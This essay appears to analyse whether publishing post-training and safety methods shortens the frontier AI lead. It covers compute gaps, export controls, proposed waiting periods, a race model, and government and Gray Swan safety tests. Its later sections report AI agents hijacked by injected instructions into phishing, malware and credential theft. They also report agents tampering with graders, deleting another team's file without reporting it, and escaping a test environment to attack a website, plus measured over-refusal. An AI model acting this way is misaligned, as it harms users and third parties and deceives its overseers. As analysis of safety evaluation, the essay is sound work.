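The most direct argument against premise 3 comes from Anson Ho's April 2026 essay for Epoch AI on whether developers with little computing power can compete. Ho also starts from the condition that if a new technique helps everyone equally, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. He argues that the spread of ideas does not favour followers by much. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when the followers release their models openly. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but also from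 universities to companies with far more computing power.

Leaders have other advantages in using new ideas. Some innovations, including the Transformer design on which nearly all language models rely, save more computation as training runs get larger. Testing an idea also takes computation, so a developer with more of it can find out sooner what works. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

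RLHF seems to have been one of the methods that work better on large models, at least in 2022, when it reduced the capability of Anthropic's small models but not its larger ones. A follower that could afford only small models would have gained less from the published method than a developer with a large model.

Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. At tenfold growth a year, a tenfold gap amounts to a 12-month lag. Even a follower that understood a leader's methods on the day of release would have to train a new model, while the leader moved further ahead.

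But premise 3 does not require followers to catch up completely. In the formula, a 1.5-fold gain for the follower alone shortens the lag by about two months, whether the leader's advantage is threefold or tenfold. Even a follower that never catches up can take away months that a cautious leader needed. Ho's point about size therefore concerns whether followers can win, rather than whether they can shorten the lead.

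His point about symmetry is the one that bears on premise 3. It applies well to methods from universities and to GRPO, which any leader can use, but less well to a leader's own method, because the leader cannot count on outsiders to improve it the way Rafailov and colleagues did with DPO.

### Saved research costs

Followers may gain more from publication than leaders because they do not have to pay for failed experiments. AI companies use most of the computation they buy for experiments, not for training the models they release. Ho notes that research costs are the main reason these companies do not yet make a profit, so a follower that avoids some of these costs can spend the money on something else.

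A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader has 10 units of computing power and a follower has 1, and both use 60% for experiments and 40% for the final training run. The leader then trains with 4 units and the follower with 0.4, a ratio of 10, which we assume corresponds to a lag of 12 months. If published results let the follower skip half of its experiments and use the saved computing power for the final run, it can train with 0.7 units. The ratio falls to 4 / 0.7 ≈ 5.7 and the lag to about nine months.

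Savings of this size are possible, but Zhipu and MiniMax spend heavily on experiments, so there is little evidence of such savings. A developer that adopts a published post-training method can skip the experiments that led to it, but must also run new ones to fit the method to its own base model.

### From useful products to computing power

A published method could also help followers indirectly, by increasing their revenue. A follower that uses the method to make its model more useful can sell that model, buy more computing power with the money and train a better base model. On this view, a paper affects the lead well beyond the gain in usefulness that researchers can measure at the time.

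Anthropic's rise shows that revenue can narrow the lead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Google traded first place on the main reasoning benchmarks for most of 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic concentrated on making its Claude models good at programming. Anthropic publicly released its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025 and added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in November its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record of 174 points. But Anthropic did not need a paper to learn RLHF, so its success is not evidence that publication narrows the lead.

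Most of today's open-weight developers are less able to follow this route, partly because they charge much less. When AISI ran long simulated attacks, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices attract customers but leave less money for chips. Releasing the weights also lets other companies sell access to the model, and the company that trained it may receive none of the fee. One such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI handled through its service for developers at the end of March 2026.

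The leader sells more products than its followers. If a published method makes every developer's model more useful, most of the extra revenue may go to the company with the best model. Extra revenue narrows the lead only if a follower's sales, and the computing power they pay for, grow faster than the leader's.

### Limits on chips

Chinese developers cannot always buy the advanced AI chips they need, even when they have the money, because the United States restricts exports of these chips to China and Chinese manufacturers do not yet make enough good ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting computing power in other countries.

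A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and measures against distillation.

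Ho already thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. American companies were building data centres worth tens of billions of dollars each, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said the gap might be widening. Ho was less sure about the longer run, because China might smuggle or rent more chips and would probably get better at making them.

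### AI-assisted research

Leaders may also pull ahead by using their best models for AI research, because they have better models than their followers and the computing power to run more copies of them. In April 2026, Ho considered this effect perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. It could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

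Frontier progress has since accelerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 on the ECI in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a gain of about 15 points in under seven months. The earlier trend was 14 points a year. AI-assisted research may be part of the reason, but the scores alone cannot establish the cause.

These developments could widen the lead even while leading developers keep publishing. A wider lead would therefore not prove that publication has no narrowing effect, because the lead might have grown even more without it.

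### The share due to published methods

No study has isolated how much of any change in the lead comes from published post-training methods. Existing measurements compare finished models, which also reflect each developer's computing power, data, staff, distillation and own research. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers would have to compare methods that leaders published with similar ones they withheld, and record when each follower began to use them, but companies rarely disclose those dates.

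Leading American companies have published less about their post-training since 2022, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question. If their papers had been the main reason followers stayed close, the lead should have grown clearly as they published less. On Epoch AI's general index it has not. On the private and public tests it has grown since January 2025, but it was smallest just after DeepSeek matched o1, whose training recipe OpenAI had not published. This suggests that followers do not depend heavily on leaders' papers, but the evidence is weak because distillation and publications by Chinese developers and universities may have replaced what the leaders stopped providing.

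GLM-5.3 shows why premise 3 is plausible but hard to test. Zhipu announced it two months after releasing GLM-5.2, with the same base model, and stated that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A follower can therefore still improve quickly through post-training alone. But Zhipu attributed the improvement to more post-training, which takes computing power and training tasks, and its statement does not show how much the company relied on published methods.

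The fall in the computation needed to match older models gives a very loose upper limit on how much publication narrows the lead. Between 2023 and 2025, the training computation needed to reach a given score on a common set of benchmarks fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match one of the leader's models after about 7 to 10 months without increasing its budget, which is close to many of the measured lags. Published post-training methods account for some of the fall, but so do distillation, better data, better training of base models, and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

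## What cautious developers need lead time for

A leader that publishes a method worth a 1.5-fold gain in effective compute may give up about two months of its lead. According to premise 4, a cautious leader would have used those months for safety work. Whether that is true depends on how long the work takes and on what leaders do when they are ahead.

### Lead time as a stock of months

A lead gives a developer time to pause before a follower catches up, and each pause uses some of that time. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest follower and both advance at the same pace. If the leader stops for two months to test and improve a model before building on it, it is still four months ahead when it resumes. If it stops for seven months, the follower overtakes it.

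Safety work shortens a developer's lead only when it must be finished before the developer can train, use or release a model. A developer that tests one model while its other teams train the next uses money and staff time without shortening its lead.

Some of this work takes only weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one where its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy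 teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features.

Research on alignment probably takes much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. In his view, studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to learn from.

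If Amodei is right, a month of lead was much less valuable for safety in 2022, when OpenAI published its InstructGPT recipe, than it is now. Publishing the recipe could have reduced the valuable time for safety work only if it still shortened the lead several years later. But a paper shortens the lead only until followers would have had the method anyway, so premise 4 is weaker for the original RLHF papers than for a method a leader might publish today.

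### The waiting periods proposed in 2026

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for frontier AI companies. One of its five principles is a limit on how fast AI models may help build their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

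Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take by itself. It will wait 14 days before it uses any frontier-advancing model in research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees have moved from capabilities work to safety projects.

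By most measurements, closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between 29% of the lead (two months of seven) and 75% (three months of four). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of that lead.

During the proposed wait, the company could still sell the new model, and its researchers could keep working with the previous one. But the wait would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the total effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

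| Measure | Length | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period proposed for all frontier companies | 60–90 days per model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days per model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to AI that far exceeds human abilities. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed such AI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. If American companies waited and Chinese ones did not, a 126-day delay would be slightly longer than a four-month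 American lead and about 60% of a seven-month one.

The six-week delay to pretraining probably reduces Anthropic's lead by far less than six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic has not stopped its other research, and in Lifland's model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much lead a company has lost.

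### How much lead would be enough

No developer has the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they closed gaps in chip export controls and stopped unauthorised distillation. That lead would belong to a group of countries, so a cautious American company could still have an American competitor only weeks behind it.

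Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any plausible American lead could provide. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures cost so little that their effect on the race is negligible, and might even be positive.

Premise 4 is strongest if the truth lies between these positions, because losing part of a lead is decisive only when adequate safety work takes about as long as the lead itself. If the work takes six weeks, a developer with a four-month lead can lose two months and still finish. If it takes ten years, the developer would not finish even with the full four months.

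A weaker version of the premise avoids this problem. Developers might find some faults in each month of testing and so lower the risk a little, however much work is needed in total. Losing two months would then always do some harm. But nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety work removes, and estimates of the time required range from weeks to many years.

### Policies that depend on competitors

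A lead may also make companies more willing to be careful. Anthropic argues in *2028* that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and skip sensible testing. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Two leading companies have written this dependence into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

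Anthropic once promised to pause development whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

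These policies are good evidence for premise 4. A company that promises to slow down when it is ahead has less reason to do so once it loses its lead. Anthropic fitted this pattern in November, when it announced the delay to its next model while Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision not to adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take every opportunity to delay, whatever others do. A developer that accepted this principle would not need a lead before it slowed down.

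In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would achieve little and would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. This answer assumes that the new leader would be at least as dangerous as the old one. It also leaves out the time gained if the company that pauses is well ahead, because the others would first have to catch up.

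### Why close competitors cut safety

The best-known mathematical model of this pressure is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

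Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Victory would then be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore cut its safety and overtake the leader if

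s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader can prevent this by choosing s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers that chance to 20%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80%.

The model supports premise 4 without assuming that the leader is more careful than its followers. In it, all the teams have the same values, and the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Adding teams raises the risk of disaster by narrowing the usual gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

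Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points to the paper's results for teams that know only their own capability. Adding teams then increases the danger when capability is low, but "at higher capability, the effect is reversed". This result concerns the number of competitors, so it does not show that a leader facing the same competitors would be less careful if it were further ahead. Ding's better argument is that pursuing the lead through tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation with China on safety.

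The model omits much that matters for publishing a safety method. In the model, teams race only once, cannot make agreements, and have fixed capabilities, so a follower cannot copy the leader. One team's safety research also cannot make another team's AI safer. Safety always slows a team down in the model, whereas RLHF made large models both safer in some respects and more useful. The model therefore explains why a short lead might be dangerous, but it does not show whether publishing RLHF did more harm than good.

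### Other uses of a lead

The winning team in the model uses its whole advantage for safety because it has no other use for it. Real companies can also use a lead to sell products or to get further ahead. In the favourable scenario of *2028*, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. If the leader used many of those months for caution, its lead would more likely shrink. Anthropic does want the time for a safety-related purpose, which is to let democracies set rules for AI, but that does not require Anthropic to slow down.

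Anthropic's recent record is mixed. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. A few weeks before the November delay, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News.

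Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's strategy largely defeats itself. Anthropic hopes its example will lead other developers to adopt better safety practices, but he argues that by competing to lead, it also encourages them to build superintelligence sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei accepts that a company can influence others' practices without being the leader. If so, wanting to influence others is a weak reason for needing a lead.

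Some observers doubt that the pauses are real. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). After the November announcement, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for post-training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The staff transfers are also hard to explain as a normal part of the development cycle.

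Premise 4 should therefore include only the part of a lead that a company would use for safety. If a leader uses a quarter of its lead for safety work, losing two months of lead means half a month less safety work. The fraction is unknown and probably differs greatly between companies.

### When the nearest competitor is also cautious

A leader's closest competitor may be as careful as the leader. OpenAI has also paused training over safety concerns, and it cancelled the release of a model in September 2026. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If Anthropic lost its lead to a company that would take similar precautions, the direct harm to safety might be small.

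Careful companies can still push one another into taking risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team wants to avoid a disaster but still cuts safety, because it would rather win itself. A company may also distrust its competitor's judgement. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the November announcement, gave the example of a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. That developer would consider it a mistake to stop alone, even if its competitor were equally sincere and thought a good outcome more likely under its own lead.

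The difference in caution between American and Chinese developers is better documented. Anthropic's *2028* cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures measure publication and resistance to misuse, not how a Chinese developer would behave if it led. Premise 4 is still more plausible for Chinese followers like these than for Anthropic's American competitors.

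### Agreements in place of a lead

Amodei argued in September that if all leading developers slowed down together, none would need a lead to be cautious, because each would have time for alignment work without losing its commercial position. He proposed that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's should check whether each company was keeping its commitments. He also proposed that democratic governments should help companies agree on limits, since some forms of coordination raise legal problems. In a blog post that Axios quoted, Anthropic also called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism for a coordinated slowdown as soon as possible.

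An agreement among American companies would make their leads over one another less important, but they would still be using up their common lead over China. This is why Lifland wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

A lead is still useful in that plan as insurance, because the further ahead the United States is if talks fail, the more slowly it can proceed. Anthropic also argues that a large lead would strengthen the American position in talks on safety, while Ding fears that the chip controls used to build that lead would spoil the talks. If a verifiable international agreement takes effect, premise 4 loses most of its importance, because developers would have time for safety work without needing to be ahead.

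### How followers depend on the leader's pace

A follower that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does. Let f be the follower's speed during a pause, as a fraction of its normal speed. Then

lead after the pause = lead before − f × length of the pause

With a six-month lead, the leader can stop for six months before the follower catches up if f = 1, or for 12 months if f = 0.5.

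In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap matters less than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and research help from American models. They focus most on distillation because its effect may be large and it seems relatively easy to reduce.

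*America First* makes a similar argument about Moonshot's Kimi K3. If much of that model's ability comes from American models, slowing American development would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The essay also credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies have adopted, so f is unlikely to be close to zero, though nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

The value of f also depends on the kind of help a follower gets. A follower that distils a leader's newest model has nothing better to copy during a pause. Smuggled chips remain useful whatever the leader does. The leader's published papers remain useful for a while, because a follower may take months to apply the methods in them, but it will eventually run out of new ones. Relying on papers therefore keeps a follower closer to the leader in normal times, but it may gain less during a long pause than a follower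 that does all its own research.

Parrack thinks the United States can also rebuild a lead after using it up. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, that advantage might allow the American company to do research 1.9 times as fast. It would then gain 0.9 months of lead for each month of work, and could recover two lost months in a little over two months.

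This estimate seems optimistic as a guide to lead time. American companies have long had more computing power, but the lead of closed models over open-weight ones has not clearly grown on Epoch AI's general index. Followers have apparently made up for much of the difference in computing power in other ways. Parrack himself warns that a lead is an illusion if another country can steal a model's weights or distil it. Anthropic delayed its next model for two reasons, one of which was to improve protection against theft, so it is using part of its lead to make the rest more secure.

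## What safety followers gain from published methods

A safety method that only the leader has does not make a follower's model safer. Premise 5 is a comparison between the loss of lead and the safety that followers gain from published methods, so a defender of publication needs to show that the safety gain is large.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy relies on competitors adopting the good safety methods it develops and publishes, which would make their models safer too. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". In the second of his essays on pacing the frontier, he argues that when many companies can build powerful models, the risk from AI depends on how carefully each of them trains its models, what safeguards it adds and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong.

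The strategy also uses competition for staff. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards in these ways, though being ahead also speeds up the field.

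Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he gives no figures. The pressure he describes affects companies that compete for the same people, so it is probably stronger on OpenAI and Google than on DeepSeek or Zhipu. All four companies can read a published paper. Publication also makes safety work cheaper, because followers don't have to pay researchers to invent their own methods. The developers least interested in safety are the least likely to pay for that research.

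### A basis for harder research

Christiano's defence of RLHF adds a benefit that does not depend on followers' products. He thinks researchers can make little progress on harder alignment problems until basic solutions exist. One such problem is that a model trained on human ratings may learn to produce work that looks good to the raters but isn't. Before anyone had trained a model on human ratings, researchers could only speculate about this problem, and the warning persuaded few people while language models still had many ordinary faults.

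More ambitious proposals need the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Developers would still have to train the systems on human judgements, which are expensive to collect, and RLHF made that kind of training practical.

Critics argue that RLHF hides the symptoms of misalignment and so makes the underlying problems harder to study. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have a deliberately weak overseer rate a model's work and a stronger one check for mistakes. He says that keeping AI systems bad at doing what people want is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public resists new ones.

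Christiano's argument justifies doing the research better than it justifies publishing it, because OpenAI could have studied the harder problems without telling anyone how RLHF worked. Publication let universities and other companies work on those problems too, though the early start was worth less than he had hoped.

### Availability, adoption and effect

A published method can benefit a follower at three levels. Availability means the follower could use the method, adoption means it does, and effect means its models behave more safely as a result. Much of the evidence in favor of publication concerns availability or adoption, but premise 5 depends on effect.

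Companies can go a long time without adopting an available method, as Microsoft probably did with RLHF for its Bing chatbot. Adoption may also have little to do with safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work on its Helpful and Harmless dataset and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most of the papers used the data to test ways of training models on human preferences, or cited the work as background. DeepSeek adopted Constitutional AI for V3, but the benefit it reported was better answers in general.

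The gain can shrink a great deal between availability and effect. Suppose that ten followers could use a published method for refusing dangerous requests, and four adopt it. In two of those four it halves the number of harmful answers, and in the other two it changes nothing. The average reduction across all ten is

(2 × 50%) / 10 = 10%

Even this reduction counts in favour of publication only for as long as the two successful followers would otherwise have lacked the method.

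### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has published some of the most detailed outside tests of how followers' models behave. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into an email, website or other material that an AI agent will read while it works. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly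 malicious requests under a common jailbreak.

CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' own services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The DeepSeek results therefore do not reflect any filters the company applies to customers' requests, but they are still a good guide to what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

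A more recent Chinese model did considerably better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the open-weight model that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, placed in emails, calendar events and documents, and selected the most effective one for each situation. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American models.

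GLM-5.2's refusals of harmful requests depended heavily on the wording. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the evaluation, but much more often than the American ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

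It is hard to tell from this whether Chinese developers are generally becoming more careful. GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the other Chinese models CAISI tested with it, so it may be an exception. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported on capability and cost but not on jailbreaks or hijacking.

CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also omitted those tests, but it did measure political censorship. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. CAISI did not investigate the cause, but a follower could adopt RLHF or Constitutional AI in full and use it to make its model agree with a government's censors.

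### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One benchmark in the tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test's scenarios took place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the program that scored the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

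| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

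Google's models cheated at rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Everyone at Google can read the same papers, and the company has its own safety researchers, so access to published methods cannot explain a difference this large. Claude Opus 5 likewise cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

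A developer can be ahead on one kind of safety and behind on another, and the order of developers changes when the test is hijacking. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that two of Google's models did best. With 15 different attacks, Gray Swan hijacked Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The worst result, 94.3%, was for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia, so weak protection is not limited to Chinese developers.

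Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Good results on its tests don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates in the table, but in July a group of its agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

### Other reasons for the differences

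None of these comparisons measures the effect of publication. That would require knowing how a follower's models would have behaved without the leader's papers. A DeepSeek model that complies with 94% of malicious requests might have complied with 99%, or the same 94%, if nobody had published anything about safety training.

The gap between leaders and followers could also support opposite views of publication, depending on its cause. Followers may have read the published methods but spend little on applying them, in which case more papers would achieve little. Or the leaders' newest models may be safer because of methods the companies have kept secret, in which case publishing those methods could help a great deal. The second explanation is plausible because the leaders have become more secretive since 2022.

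Part of the measured gap may come from safeguards outside the model. For its safety tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on, including programs that check requests on particular subjects, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. It cautions that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially for safety. A leader's papers on RLHF would not give a follower these safeguards.

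A follower that uses distillation, training its model on a leader's answers, may pick up the leader's refusals along with its skills, or it may remove the refusals before training. Either way, distillation would affect the safety of the follower's model even if the leader had published nothing. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and warned that the Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

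### An experiment with Anthropic's dataset

Training the same base model with and without published safety data gives better evidence of the data's effect. Chehbouni and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They chose three small, older base models with no extensive safety training, so that they could attribute any change to the data. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness comparisons, which make up about 73% of the dataset, and another on the full dataset. Both versions were trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

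The researchers then used XSTest, a benchmark that contains unsafe prompts as well as safe ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. They generated 25 answers to each prompt and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Base model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full dataset |
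|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but it also made them refuse many safe ones. The GPT-2 model's refusal rate was only about 27 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, so much of what it learned was to refuse in general. Some apparent refusals were expressions of confusion. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of this model's answers, and the researchers noticed that models trained on the full dataset more often apologised for not understanding the question.

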